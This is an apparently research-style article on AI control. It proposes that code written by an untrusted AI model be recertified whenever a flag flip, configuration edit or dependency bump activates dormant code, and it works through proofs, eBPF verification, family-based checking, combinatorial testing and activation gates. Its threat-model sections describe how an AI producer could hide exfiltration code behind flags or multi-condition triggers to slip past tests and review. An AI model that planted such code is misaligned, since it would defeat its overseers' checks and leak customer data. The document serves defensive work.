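# Recertifying code at activation: feature-flag flips, configuration edits and dependency bumps

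## Certificates, dormant code and activation

Recertification at activation is a policy for running code from an untrusted source, such as an AI model. Whoever runs the code asks for evidence that it is safe before accepting it, as is common practice. The policy also requires new evidence whenever a change outside the source text lets code run that could not run before. Such changes are routine and include flipping a feature flag, editing a configuration setting or updating a library.

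Some of the vocabulary comes from older work on untrusted code. The *code producer*, here the AI model, supplies the code. The *code consumer* receives it and sets a *safety policy*, a rule precise enough to check. A *certificate* is checkable evidence that the code obeys the policy, anything from a machine-checked proof to a signed record of tests.

AI tools already generate about 30% of the Python code contributed to GitHub, according to reports cited by Danial and Khan (2026) in *TrustedCode*. They add that formal verification of this code remains limited in practice because specifications are hard to write and programs are hard to verify against them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A human set the intent and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. The project accepts them solely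 because a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) or a verified checker accepts them.

### Proof-carrying code

That way of working descends from *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), which showed how an operating-system kernel could safely run machine code from an untrusted source. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the general method a year later.

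The consumer first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains rules, which list the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe, and an interface, which states what will be true when the consumer calls the code and what must be true when the code returns. In Necula and Lee's example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user process, containing a tag and a data word. A process may install code that reads the process's own entry, but the code may overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. As a *precondition*, the kernel guarantees that it will call the code with the address of the process's entry in a particular register.

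The producer then writes the program, seven instructions in this case. A standard procedure works through it backwards from the last instruction and collects everything that must hold for each read and write to be a permitted one. Call the result VC, for verification condition. The producer has to prove this:

```
for every starting state:  precondition  implies  VC
```

The consumer receives the proof with the code. It recomputes the formula from the code it received, then checks that the proof proves that formula. It has to trust only the checker and its own policy. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on the table example. For their main experiment they wrote four packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic; the longest had 47 instructions and took 2.35 milliseconds to validate.

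Tampering with the code does not let an attacker get around the policy. Altered code nearly always yields a different formula, which the old proof does not prove, and any altered program that still passes also obeys the policy. Finding the proof is the laborious part, and the producer does it. Necula and Lee named automating proof-finding as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

Necula saw an advantage in verifying each program only once, however often it runs. But the safety theorem holds only if execution starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, and that state can include the value of a flag. If the proof assumes that the flag is off, the theorem no longer applies once the flag is turned on, even though the code has not changed, whereas a proof that covers both values remains valid. A certificate's *certificate scope* is the set of configurations for which someone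 has established its claim.

### Signatures, tests and reviews

Most code is distributed with weaker evidence than a proof. A cryptographic signature shows who signed the code, but not how it behaves. Necula thought signatures a weak basis for trust because they rest on personal authority, and trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act maliciously. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, makes the same distinction for AI agents. He proposes that a consequential action should carry a short cryptographic proof that it satisfies a formal policy. The receiver can check this proof without inspecting the agent. So far the proposal consists of mathematics and a roadmap.

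Gabbay acknowledges that a valid certificate does not show that the policy was the right one. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, likewise claims only that a stated specification holds under named assumptions, and does not try to prove correctness against the outside world.

Tests take less effort and need no formal specification. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) builds evidence for reviewers of coding agents from generated tests, and keeps a test only if it first fails on the unpatched code. But *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) warns that a program that passes its existing tests may still misbehave in cases those tests don't exercise. For example, tests run under the current configuration never reach code that the configuration switches off.

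The results of audits and reviews usually apply to one fixed version of the software. *Attestable Audit* (2026) ties an audit's verdicts to a digest, a short fingerprint of the software. The certificate is issued before deployment, and the consumer reuses it each time it verifies a deployment. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, also ties its certificates to a named version. *SoK* (2026), a study of how those evaluations fail, points out that when software is released weekly or daily, an evaluation that takes months ends with a certificate for a build that is long out of date. A flag flip creates the opposite problem, because it changes the software's behaviour but leaves the version and digest the same, so a check on either still succeeds.

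### From merge to activation

Code passes through four moments on its way to having an effect, and most controls sit at the early ones.

| Moment | What happens | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | The consumer accepts a patch into the shared source | The source text |
| Build | A build system compiles the source together with its libraries | The artefact, meaning the file or image that will run |
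| Deployment | Operators install the artefact on machines | Where the code is present |
| Activation | A change lets code run that could not run before | Which of the code can take effect |

A *feature flag* is a named switch that running software looks up to decide which path to take. At the delivery company DoorDash, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each flag has three layers: a constant that holds its name, a wrapper function that looks up its value for a given user or country, and the business logic that calls the wrapper. In outline:

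```
NEW_EXPORT = "new-export"              # the flag's name

function new_export_on(user):          # looks up the current value
    return flags.get_boolean(NEW_EXPORT, user.id, user.country)

function export(user):                 # business logic
    if new_export_on(user):
        run_new_export(user)
    else:
        run_old_export(user)
```

While the flag is off for everyone, `run_new_export` is *dormant code*, meaning that it is deployed but the current configuration keeps it from running. Turning the flag on activates the code without a merge, build or deployment. Turning the flag off again is also an activation if the old path had stopped running in the meantime. At DoorDash, the three layers are in different files, and tools that work from syntax trees cannot follow the links between them. A reviewer who sees only a patch to the business logic may have little idea what controls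 it.

A *configuration setting* is a value such as an address, a limit or a mode that software reads from outside its source, at start-up or while running. A *dependency* is a package that the software uses and somebody else usually maintains, and it often has dependencies of its own. A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package, direct and indirect, that a build should use. Raising a version number there can be a one-line edit, but it may bring in a lot of new code or satisfy a condition in the project's existing code, such as "if the library is version 3 or later". Unlike a flag flip, a version change normally needs a new build and deployment, so activation and deployment happen together. The *configuration* consists of flag values, settings, resolved dependency versions and the surrounding environment.

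Rushby (2008) had already observed in *Runtime Certification* that traditional certification calls for the software, its context and its evidence in final form, whereas developers often leave the final configuration open until integration, loading or even run time. Rushby concluded that the basic framework for certification needed an overhaul.

### Why an untrusted producer makes the gap matter

When the producer is honest, the main risk of late activation is an accident. *Automatic Quality Assurance and Release (Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 18122)* (2018) describes one at the trading firm Knight Capital, where reusing a flag's name reactivated dead code. An untrusted producer could deliberately cause the same kind of event, and could choose how to divide the work between the dormant code and the change that activates it.

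Suppose the safety policy forbids customer records from leaving the company network. One patch adds a function that sends records to whatever address a certain setting holds. The setting is empty, so nothing leaves. A later patch calls that function from behind a flag, and the flag is off. Under the configuration in which the consumer tested them, both patches obey the policy. Then an operator fills in the address for some unrelated purpose, and a month later a colleague turns on the flag. Neither of them has touched source code, so a process that reviews only source changes has nothing to look at. (A checker that had considered every possible address would have rejected the first patch. That is the best argument for wide certificates, and it recurs below.)

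He and Yu (2026) argue in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* that when AI agents manage cloud infrastructure, actions that are each approved might together cause a serious failure. Their example combines opening a firewall, widening a role's permissions, rolling back a service and exporting logs. They do not measure how often this happens.

The incident evidence does not establish how likely an AI model is to plant code in this way. Knight Capital was an accident, so it shows that systems can fail at activation, but not how often an adversary would choose that point. The threat is inferred from what a capable producer could do if the checking process looks at patches one by one.

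### The question and three answers to it

Should an activation need a certificate of its own, even when nobody has edited the source?

One view is that activation should not require recertification, because the consumer should certify every configuration in advance. A proof that holds for all values of a flag does this well, but testing does not, because thirty independent on-off flags give more than a billion combinations and no one can test against a library version that does not exist yet.

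The second answer is to certify at activation. Before a change takes effect, a control called an *activation gate* works out the resulting configuration and refuses the change unless a valid certificate covers it. Producing or checking that certificate is *recertification*. The consumer then needs certificates only for configurations it means to use, but recertification delays the change, which could be painful in an emergency. It need not involve a full evaluation each time. *Secure Software Development in the Era of Fluid Multi-party Open Software* (2021) calls full recertification wasteful when developers modify an already certified system, and calls for automated "delta evaluation" that finds which security properties a change affects. The proposal is meant for source edits, but it would save work in the same way for a flag.

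A consumer could also restrict what any of the code can do, using a sandbox or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions at run time, instead of predicting which code will run.

These answers are compatible, and a sensible consumer would probably use all of them somewhere. Certifying at activation is worthwhile only where certifying everything in advance would take too many resources and run-time limits are too coarse to express the safety policy. Its value therefore depends mainly on how often both conditions hold. A certificate can already lapse while the source stays the same. Under the scheme in *Attestable Audit*, a security flaw in the hardware platform leads to revocation of the affected platform version, and certificates from that version then fail verification until someone reruns the computation on the repaired platform.

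### Has anyone proposed the whole policy?

A limited search, with two passes through the preprint literature and one through the web, found no paper that proposes or tests recertification at activation as a complete policy for code from an untrusted model. Several papers come close, with different approaches.

In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) raised what he called a provocative possibility, that adaptive systems might use design-time analysis methods while running and so be certified just in time. *Configuration Testing* (2019) describes a more everyday version for settings, in which engineers run tests with the exact values they are about to deploy. The Dagstuhl report sketches checks for someone turning on an old flag, such as a warning that the associated code has not changed recently. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "certified activation" for AI-proposed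 revisions to formal specifications. The old specification stays in force while the system gathers evidence on the candidate, which replaces it only once the evidence passes a threshold. This changes the specification but not the code under it.

He and Yu's design looks most like an activation gate. An AI agent can propose infrastructure changes but has no credentials to make them. Each change needs a signed certificate tied to the current version of the policy and to supporting evidence (for a code deployment, test results and build provenance). Just before execution, a separate broker checks that the certificate is still valid and that the live system has not drifted from that evidence. However, the certificate covers the authorisation of an action, and a proof about the code is optional. The preliminary evaluation used 500 sample proposals over 2,500 attempts, on one workstation with simulated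 targets.

Kim and Kang (2026) describe the nearest mechanism for flags in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, a study of the servers through which AI agents reach outside tools. They found that when a request omits the visibility field, version 1.4 of GitHub's server creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. A request formed for version 1.4 but executed by version 1.3 can therefore expose private work. Their remedy includes a signed manifest that lists digests of the program and its configuration and a snapshot of its feature flags. If a listed flag changes, the system must register a new version, and an approved request cannot carry over to it automatically. In a preregistered comparison of six pending requests, the method completed the three whose results stayed private and blocked the three whose results would have become public, whereas blanket approval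 of new releases let all six through.

Their method protects requests already under way and checks whether a replacement program would give a request the same effect. It does not check whether newly enabled code obeys a consumer's safety policy. It also relies on the operator to declare which flags and settings matter, so a flag missing from the manifest can change without triggering anything.

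## Which configurations a certificate covers

Whether an activation needs new evidence depends on what the existing evidence established, and a little notation makes that precise. Write P for the program, c for a configuration, and P_c for the program as it behaves under that configuration. A certificate with scope S makes this claim:

```
for every configuration c in S:  P_c satisfies the policy, if assumptions E hold
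```

The assumptions E are facts about the surroundings that the evidence relies on without checking, such as the correctness of the compiler.

Suppose an operator wants to move a running system from configuration c to c'. The certificate still applies if c' is in its scope S and the program, policy and assumptions have not changed since the certificate's date. Otherwise, the move needs new evidence. Some flag flips therefore need recertification and others do not. If S already contains both values of the flag, the activation gate only has to look up whether c' is in S.

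### An export flag and its destination

Suppose again that a company forbids customer records from leaving its internal network, and that an AI model has written an export feature for it. The flag `bulk_export` turns the feature on and is off by default. The setting `export_host` names the machine that receives the records and defaults to an internal machine. If the flag and the setting each have two possible values, there are four configurations.

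| `bulk_export` | `export_host` | What happens | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | internal | No export | Satisfied |
| off | external | No export | Satisfied |
| on | internal | Records go to an internal machine | Satisfied |
| on | external | Records leave the network | Violated |

One operator asks to turn the flag on, and another asks for an external host. A checker that applies each request to the defaults checks "on, internal" for the first and "off, external" for the second, and approves both. Each approval is correct for the configuration checked, but once both changes are live, the records go to the external host. Applying each request to the live configuration instead would block whichever change came second, provided the two approvals did not overlap in time.

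How much checking these changes need depends on the certificate that the company already holds:

| Scope of the certificate | Move to "on, internal" | Move to "off, external" | Move to "on, external" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defaults only | New evidence needed | New evidence needed | New evidence needed, and no honest certificate can supply it |
| Flag off, or host internal | Covered | Covered | Outside the scope, so the gate refuses |
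| All four, after a patch that makes the export code reject external hosts | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The middle row gives the widest scope that a truthful certificate can have for the code as the model wrote it. This scope depends on the flag and the setting together, so separate lists of permitted values cannot express it. Lists that permit both values of the flag and both hosts also permit the one combination that violates the policy. A company that validates each setting separately would have to rule out either the external host or the feature.

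Two certificates for the same program, policy and assumptions together cover every configuration that either one covers. A consumer that keeps its old certificates can therefore return to an earlier configuration without waiting for new evidence, for example when an operator has to undo a change quickly. A new build changes the program, however, so all the old certificates lapse unless someone shows that the build did not change the certified behaviour.

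### What counts as configuration

A certificate's scope is a set of configurations, so defining it requires deciding what a configuration includes. In *An Extended Model of Software Configuration*, Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams (2022) treat feature flags and ordinary settings as one subject, partly because interviews with practitioners in an earlier study had found no firm line between them. They also found that researchers studying the same software system may define its configuration differently. Two certificates for "all configurations" of a program could therefore cover different sets.

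When a certificate omits a setting, the kind of evidence determines which of the setting's values it covers. A proof that treats everything the program reads as unknown and does not mention the setting holds for every value of that setting. A test report that omits the setting covers only the value it had on the test machine, which may not have been recorded. A certificate based on tests should therefore list the value of every setting that the tested code could read, including those the tester thought irrelevant.

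A certificate's assumptions should also include facts outside the code and configuration. Suppose `export_host` holds the name of a machine, and the proof assumes that this machine is inside the company. If an administrator points the name at a rented server, the records leave the company even though no flag, setting or line of source has changed. The policy can change too. If the company decides that some records may no longer go even to internal analytics machines, the old certificate remains true but proves compliance only with the old policy.

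Koomullil's proposed "assurance card" could record such limits, although it is designed for the outputs of language models. It has separate fields for scope and freshness, and each deployment applies a published policy to decide whether to accept, reject or downgrade what the card covers. The card is still a specification, and nobody has yet compiled it with the rest of the software. One of Koomullil's pilots shows why scope may need measuring. It tested a certificate for numerical representations of texts, which requires that edits that change a text's meaning move its representation further than edits that preserve the meaning. That condition held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. The checker was sound in both cases, but it could not certify most of the short queries because they did not meet the condition.

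### Changing configuration while the program runs

"P_c satisfies the policy" normally means that the program obeys the policy if it starts under c and keeps running under c. A live flag flip is different because the program carries over whatever it stored under the old configuration.

In the export example, suppose the feature puts jobs into a queue, and a background worker later sends each one to the current `export_host` without checking the flag. An operator starts exporting records to the internal machine, turns the flag off while jobs are still waiting, and then changes `export_host` to an external host. The final configuration is "off, external", which the table marks as safe, but the worker sends the remaining records out of the network.

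The certificate can close this gap by covering every stored state that the old configuration might leave behind, or the operator can close it by emptying the queue and restarting. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the requirement would go into the precondition.

The order of changes matters for a similar reason. Going from "on, internal" to "off, external" takes two edits. If the host changes first, the system passes through the forbidden configuration, "on, external". A gate has to check each step or apply both edits at once.

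### Fixing the configuration before the check

The narrowest way to certify is to fix c, simplify the program accordingly and verify what remains. Linux does this routinely for eBPF programs, which are small programs that applications load into the operating-system kernel to filter network traffic or trace activity. A verifier in the kernel determines whether the program is safe, without a proof from the producer.

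The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes a two-step check. The verifier first examines the structure of the program's jumps. It then simulates every possible path from the first instruction, tracking what each register and slot of working memory could contain. After a comparison such as "is x greater than 8?", it records that x is at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other. The verifier rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it, accesses memory out of bounds or passes the wrong kind of argument to a kernel function.

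To save work, the verifier stops checking a path if an earlier path that passed had reached the same instruction in a state that includes the current one. The same reasoning applies to a certificate's scope, since a case within a set that has already passed needs no new check.

The configuration enters before any of this happens. Most applications load eBPF programs through a library called libbpf, and the Linux kernel documentation's *libbpf Overview* divides the process into phases. After opening the program file, the application can set the initial values of global variables. The kernel then verifies and loads the program, which does not run until the application attaches it to some event, such as the arrival of a packet. A flag can be one of those variables:

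```
const volatile bool bulk_mode = false;   // set before loading, then frozen

if (bulk_mode)
    copy_many();                         // unreachable while the value is false
else
    copy_one();
```

The loader puts such constants into a *map*, a storage area that eBPF programs and ordinary applications can share, and freezes it before loading the program. Freezing makes the contents permanently read-only (eBPF Docs, *BPF Syscall BPF_MAP_FREEZE command*). The verifier can then treat the values as known constants and ignore code they make unreachable.

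*Track read-only map contents as known scalars in BPF verifiers* (Nakryiko, 2019) proposed the kernel change that lets the verifier treat read-only map contents as known values. Its test programs loop over the constants 2, 3, 4 and 5. One loop continues while the current number is odd, so it never starts. Another continues while the number is below 5, so it stops after three rounds. The verifier accepts both programs when it knows the values, but would otherwise reject them because it could not prove that they finish. If someone replaced the 5 with a 4, the second loop would run past the end of the array, so the verdict applies to the program together with those four numbers.

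More recent kernel code prunes earlier. In the Linux kernel's *const_fold.c* (2026), a first pass finds the registers that hold known constants at each instruction, including values read from read-only maps. A second pass replaces each conditional jump whose outcome is certain with an unconditional one. If two paths put different values in the same register, the pass treats the value as unknown, and a jump that depends on it keeps both branches. According to Starovoitov, who wrote the patch, both passes run before the main verification, which also checks that the precomputed constants match its own.

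Flipping a flag held in a frozen map forces a new check. The kernel verifies a program each time it is loaded, as *eBPF Syscall* (Starovoitov, Stringer and Kerrisk) documents, and the freeze command blocks later changes to the map by system call. To turn `bulk_mode` on, an operator therefore has to supply a new constant and load the program again, and the verifier then examines the branch it previously ignored. A major operating system thus already recertifies code at activation, although its designers had ordinary kernel safety in mind.

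Developers can also keep the flag in a map that stays writable. The verifier then treats the value as unknown, so the program loads only if both branches pass, and operators can flip the flag later without another check. For each flag, eBPF developers can thus choose whether to check a single value and recheck at every flip, or check both branches once at the start. Checking a single value lets them load programs whose safety depends on that value, as with Nakryiko's loops.

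A narrow certificate is useful only if the configuration does not change after the check, and the kernel's developers have had to correct the code that ensures this more than once. When Nakryiko posted his patch, Daniel Borkmann, another kernel developer, pointed out that it accepted a read-only marking on one handle to the map as evidence that the map itself was read-only. A 2021 fix to the kernel's *bpf* code dealt with writes that began before the map was frozen but finished after verification, which left the program with a value the verifier had not examined. The verifier now treats a value as constant only if the map is frozen and no write is pending. It also requires a separate marking that stops eBPF programs from writing to the map, because freezing alone does not.

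The security company Rapid7 lists a related flaw in its vulnerability database. The kernel could calculate and store a map's digest before the map was frozen, so a trusted loader might check the old digest while loading altered contents. The fix was to refuse a digest for any map not yet frozen.

The verifier establishes low-level properties, namely that the program finishes, stays within its memory and calls kernel functions correctly. The kernel also limits which functions each type of program may call. None of this would establish that customer records stay on the internal network. That policy concerns where data goes, so it would need a different checker, probably one that can handle a much larger program. eBPF is good evidence that checking a fixed configuration at load time is practical for small programs and simple properties, but weak evidence about larger programs or more complex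 properties.

### Verifying every configuration together

Researchers on *software product lines*, families of related programs built from shared code by selecting features, have long had to deal with large numbers of configurations. Verifying each product separately repeats most of the work. In 2010 Classen and colleagues proposed the *featured transition system* as a way to share that work across products. A transition system is a diagram of the states a program can be in and the steps between them. The featured version attaches a condition to each step, and the step exists only in configurations that meet the condition.

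For the export example, let `bulk` mean that the flag is on and `ext` that the host is external:

```
idle   -- collect records  [bulk]     -->  ready
ready  -- send inside      [not ext]  -->  idle
ready  -- send outside     [ext]      -->  leaked
```

The checker explores this diagram once. Beside each state it records the configurations that can reach it. All four can be in `idle`, where the program starts. Only the two with `bulk` can reach `ready`, and only the one with both `bulk` and `ext` can reach `leaked`. Since the policy forbids `leaked`, the result is a condition under which the program violates the policy:

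```
violation:  bulk and ext
scope S:    (not bulk) or (not ext)
```

The formula on the second line is the widest truthful scope from the earlier table, and the checker derived it without anyone having to guess it. An activation gate can evaluate the formula for each proposed configuration, with no further analysis until the program, the policy or an assumption changes. This is probably the most useful kind of certificate for a consumer that expects frequent flag flips.

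Product-line researchers call this *family-based* verification. How much work it saves depends on how much the flags interact. If a program has thirty flags and only three affect exports, the checker needs conditions on only those three when it examines the exporter. In the worst case, the conditions keep multiplying and the work grows exponentially again. *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (2018) develops one remedy, which is to treat a group of configurations as a single, more permissive one. If the permissive version satisfies a safety policy, so does every member of the group. If it fails, the grouping itself may have caused the failure, so the checker has to split the group and try again.

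*Featured Team Automata* (2021) extended the basic method to systems of communicating components, *Featured Games* (2020) to two-player games, and *Towards a Feature mu-Calculus Targeting SPL Verification* (2016) to a more expressive logic for stating properties. Thüm and colleagues applied the family-based idea to deductive proofs about programs in 2012, so its use is not limited to diagrams.

Feature flags are in one respect easier to verify than product lines. Product-line features are often fixed at build time, whereas a flag is an ordinary variable in the running code. A verifier that treats this variable as unknown, as the eBPF verifier treats values read from a writable map, needs no special technique to cover both of the flag's values.

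A featured transition system is a diagram of the program, and it proves nothing about any step it leaves out. A diagram supplied by the untrusted AI model deserves no more trust than the code does, so the consumer would have to extract the diagram from the code with its own tools or demand a proof that the two match. The usual form of the method also assumes that each run keeps one configuration from start to finish, so it would miss the leftover jobs in the export queue unless the diagram included steps for the flips themselves.

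Product lines usually come with rules about which combinations are legal. The company could adopt a rule that `bulk_export` requires an internal host. It would then verify only the three legal configurations, and the certificate would be straightforward. In a product line, the build tool can enforce such a rule by refusing to build an illegal product. With live flags, the company would still need an activation gate to enforce the rule at each change, but the gate would only have to check a short rule.

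### Testing a sample of combinations

When nobody can write a formal specification, or the program is too large to verify, the consumer can run tests under a selection of configurations. The number of configurations makes this hard. A program with n independent on-off flags has 2^n of them, which for 403 flags is a 122-digit number.

The number of pairs grows much more slowly:

```
403 × 402 / 2 = 81,003 pairs of flags
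```

Each pair of flags has four combinations of values, and one test run exercises one combination for every pair at once, so very few runs can cover them all. Twelve are enough for 403 flags. Every flag is off in the first run, which covers the case where both flags in a pair are off. Each flag is on in six of the other eleven runs, with a different set of six for each flag. This is possible because there are 462 ways to choose six runs from eleven. Any two of these sets must overlap, so both flags in a pair are on together in at least one run. The sets also differ, so each flag is on in some run where the other is off.

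These twelve runs would catch the export problem if `export_host` were one of the two-valued settings in the plan and the tests checked whether records left the network. Settings with more values need more runs, but testing every pair is still feasible for quite large systems.

Studies of real failures support stopping at pairs, or a little beyond. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compiled several of these studies in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), a paper associated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each reported failure. One or two conditions accounted for about 97% of the failures in medical devices, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. No failure in the collection needed more than six.

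Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues cite a study of eight small to medium-sized systems in which configuration options interacted far less than in the combinatorial worst case. They also cite work that mapped which flags in the Chrome browser affect which modules. A tester could use such a map to focus on flags that affect the same modules, although modules may still influence each other through shared data.

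This evidence comes from faults that people made by accident, and some of its force disappears when the producer can choose the combination. Honest programmers seldom write code that fails only when seven unrelated flags have particular values. Somebody who wants to avoid detection can do so in one line:

```
if f1 and f2 and not f3 and f4 and not f5 and f6 and f7:
    send_records_outside()
```

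Seven flags have 128 combinations of values, so twelve runs leave at least 116 untested, and a producer that knows the test plan can pick one of those. The condition above would look suspicious to a reviewer, but the producer could spread it over several functions and patches. The historical data may also understate complicated interactions among accidental faults, because failures that need many conditions to coincide are rare and so rarely reported.

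Choosing the test configurations at random, and keeping them secret, stops the producer from working around the plan. Suppose each flag is on in half of the runs and the tests recognise the violation whenever the trigger is met. The chance that m runs expose a trigger with k conditions is then:

```
1 - (1 - 1/2^k)^m
```

A thousand runs would almost certainly expose a trigger with seven conditions, but would have only about a one in a thousand chance of exposing one with twenty. Adding a condition takes the producer almost no effort, while each one roughly doubles the number of tests the consumer needs.

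The producer is also constrained, because a trigger does no harm until it occurs in the live system. If the producer has no influence over the flags, a combination of twenty arbitrary values may never occur, leaving the code dormant. A patient producer would choose a combination that the company is likely to reach but unlikely to test. Knowledge of the release plan would help a great deal, and an AI model that works on the codebase may well have it.

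Checking at activation suits this threat better than sampling does. The producer can choose among an enormous number of configurations, but the operator moves to only one at a time, so the gate has to examine only that one. If a change would set the twenty flags to the values that enable the harmful path, tests under the resulting configuration run with that path enabled, however many conditions the producer used. The tests still need an input that takes the program down that path. If the producer also made the code depend on a particular customer number, testing the right configuration would miss it unless the tests included that customer.

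## Intercepting activations and tying a certificate to the running system

Checking at activation helps only if every activation passes through the gate, and if the machines then run the configuration that the gate approved.

### The gate's procedure

A gate could work in seven steps. Most have precedents in deployed systems, but the full sequence is a proposed design.

1. The gate receives the proposed change and the identity of whoever wants it. A change that reaches the running system by another route gets no check at all.
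2. It computes the full resulting configuration by applying the change to the live configuration and filling in defaults, overrides and exact dependency versions. A gate that looked only at the edit might approve a new export host without noticing that the export flag was already on for some customers.
3. It finds the enabled code, which includes existing code that the change makes behave differently. Without this step the gate can still look up whether a certificate applies, but if none does, nobody knows which code the new tests have to reach.
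4. It looks for a certificate whose scope contains the new configuration and whose program, policy and assumptions still match. If it skipped this, test results gathered with a feature off could pass for evidence about the feature when on. If no certificate applies, the gate refuses the change until someone supplies one.
5. It signs a decision that identifies the configuration, the certificate and the policy. Otherwise the software that applies changes cannot tell a real approval from a forged one, and investigators have no reliable record afterwards.
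6. It applies exactly the configuration that it approved, provided that the live configuration has not changed since the check. Without that condition it may create a combination that nobody examined.
7. It confirms what is running by comparing the approved configuration with what each machine has loaded. Without this step, a machine that missed the update, or that somebody edited by hand, can stay in an unapproved state indefinitely.

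Finding the enabled code is probably the least reliable step, because analysis tools can fail to trace what a flag controls, as happened at DoorDash. A mistake here leads to tests that miss something, but it doesn't cause the gate to accept a certificate that fails to cover the configuration, because the scope check doesn't use this step's result.

The information for the last step should not come from the untrusted program, which could report whatever the gate expects. The process that starts the program or delivers its configuration is a better source.

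### Covering every channel

The first step applies *complete mediation*, a computer security design principle from 1975. It requires a check on every access to every protected object, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also calls for caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, which must be updated whenever the underlying permissions change. For an activation gate, the protected object is the running configuration, and the relevant accesses are those that can change it.

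There are more of these than a change-management process usually lists:

| Channel | Example of an activation | Where a gate could intercept it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag service | Someone turns on `bulk_export` | In the service, before it publishes the new value |
| Configuration store | Someone edits `export_host` | On each write to the store |
| Environment variables | A process restarts with a different host | In the system that starts processes |
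| Database rows read as policy | Someone adds a row that permits a new destination | On writes to that table |
| Package resolver | The build picks a newer library from a permitted range | After the resolver fixes exact versions, before release |
| Rollback tool | An operator restores last week's settings | In the tool, through the same procedure as any other change |

Database rows are awkward because the application itself may write to the table thousands of times a day. If a table controls what code may do, the consumer must either restrict who can write to it or obtain a certificate that holds for any contents. Operators can easily overlook rollback tools because they think of a rollback as a return to safety. The old configuration's certificate may well still be valid, but not if the company has since tightened its policy.

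Such a list of channels may be incomplete, but a second check where the program receives its configuration can guard against omissions. The component that delivers flags and settings would accept only configurations signed by the gate. A change made through a forgotten channel would then fail to take effect, and somebody would notice. Frozen values in eBPF programs have a similar effect.

This works only if the program has no other source of instructions. AI-written code could look for a file with a particular name, or fetch a web page and treat one word on it as a switch. The consumer needs to restrict what the program can read, or require a certificate that treats everything the program reads as unknown. Some triggers, such as a date passing, involve no change that a gate could intercept, so run-time limits must handle them.

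### Binding an approval to content

An approval of "the export service, version 2.3, with exports on" is only as reliable as the names in it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users. It describes a threat in which an attacker takes a release tag, a name that points to a particular revision of the source, and repoints it at a malicious revision. Everyone who then asks for that release gets the attacker's code.

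A cryptographic digest avoids this because it depends on the content. If anyone alters a single character, the digest almost certainly changes, and with a well-chosen digest function nobody has a practical way to construct different content with the same digest. A gate's approval could look like this:

```
target          export service, production
program         digest of the artefact
dependencies    digest of the list of exact versions and their contents
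configuration   digest of {bulk_export: on, export_host: internal, ...}
policy          digest of the safety policy
certificate     digest of the certificate that the gate relied on
base            configuration version 41
```

The target matters because an approval that is sound in one place may be dangerous in another. Without a target, somebody could take an approval for a test system with fake customer records and reuse it in production. SLSA similarly requires that a code review approval given in one project's repository not carry over to another's.

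Anything that affects behaviour but is missing from the digest can change without invalidating the approval. SLSA gives an example from build caches, which store compiled pieces of a program for reuse. Suppose a cache identifies each piece only by the digest of its source file. An attacker compiles the file that checks permissions with a compiler option that makes the check always succeed, and the result is stored in the cache. Later builds from the same unmodified source then reuse the compromised piece. SLSA recommends identifying each entry by all of its inputs, including the compiler and its options. A certificate that identifies source code but leaves out feature flags has the same weakness.

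The configuration digest also has to cover the values the program will use. If the settings file omits `export_host` and the flag service supplies a default, somebody can redirect the records by changing the default, without changing the file's digest. The gate therefore has to fill in every default before it computes the digest. It should also write the values in a fixed order and format, so the same configuration always produces the same digest.

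A certificate with a wide scope can contain the program's digest and a formula for the scope, such as "flag off, or host internal", because it can't list a digest for every configuration it covers. The gate evaluates the formula and then issues a single-use approval for the configuration the operator requested. The certificate itself may stay useful for months.

Consumers can use an existing format for the signed documents. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a piece of software, and in-toto is a widely used framework for writing them. An attestation states its claim explicitly, for instance which sources and build command produced a file, whereas a bare signature conveys only what the signer and receiver have agreed that the key means. SLSA defines an in-toto attestation called a *verification summary*, which records who checked an artefact, when, against which policy and on what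 evidence, and whether it passed. This is close to the record the gate needs in step 5.

The standard summary has no field for flag values or settings. A consumer could add one, since the format permits extra fields, but it also requires software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. An older verifier would therefore ignore the added field and accept the summary for every configuration of the artefact. A separate attestation type for activations would be safer, because a verifier that doesn't recognise the type has no basis for accepting it.

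### Two approvals from the same starting point

Digests alone do not prevent the two `bulk_export` requests, each acceptable on its own, from violating the policy together. If the gate checks both before either takes effect, it signs two valid approvals, and the system could then apply both.

A version check prevents this. The configuration store numbers each state, and each approval includes the number of the state that the gate started from:

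```
version 41:   flag off, host internal

request A:    flag on         gives "on, internal"     approved, base 41
request B:    host external   gives "off, external"    approved, base 41

apply A:      live version is 41    accepted, live version becomes 42
apply B:      live version is 42    rejected as stale
recheck B:    gives "on, external"  outside the scope, refused
```

If B arrives first, the host changes and the gate rejects the flag. In either order, the forbidden combination never goes live. The store must compare the version and write the new state in one atomic operation, because otherwise both requests could read version 41 before either writes.

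A digest of the live configuration can't replace the version number, because it would miss a change that was later reversed. Suppose someone turns exports on and then off again after the gate has approved a new host. The flags and settings are back where they started, so their digest still matches, but export jobs may remain in the queue, and the worker would send them to the new host. The version number has gone up by two, so the store rejects the approval and the gate has to repeat its check. The repeated check will find the problem only if it covers the queue.

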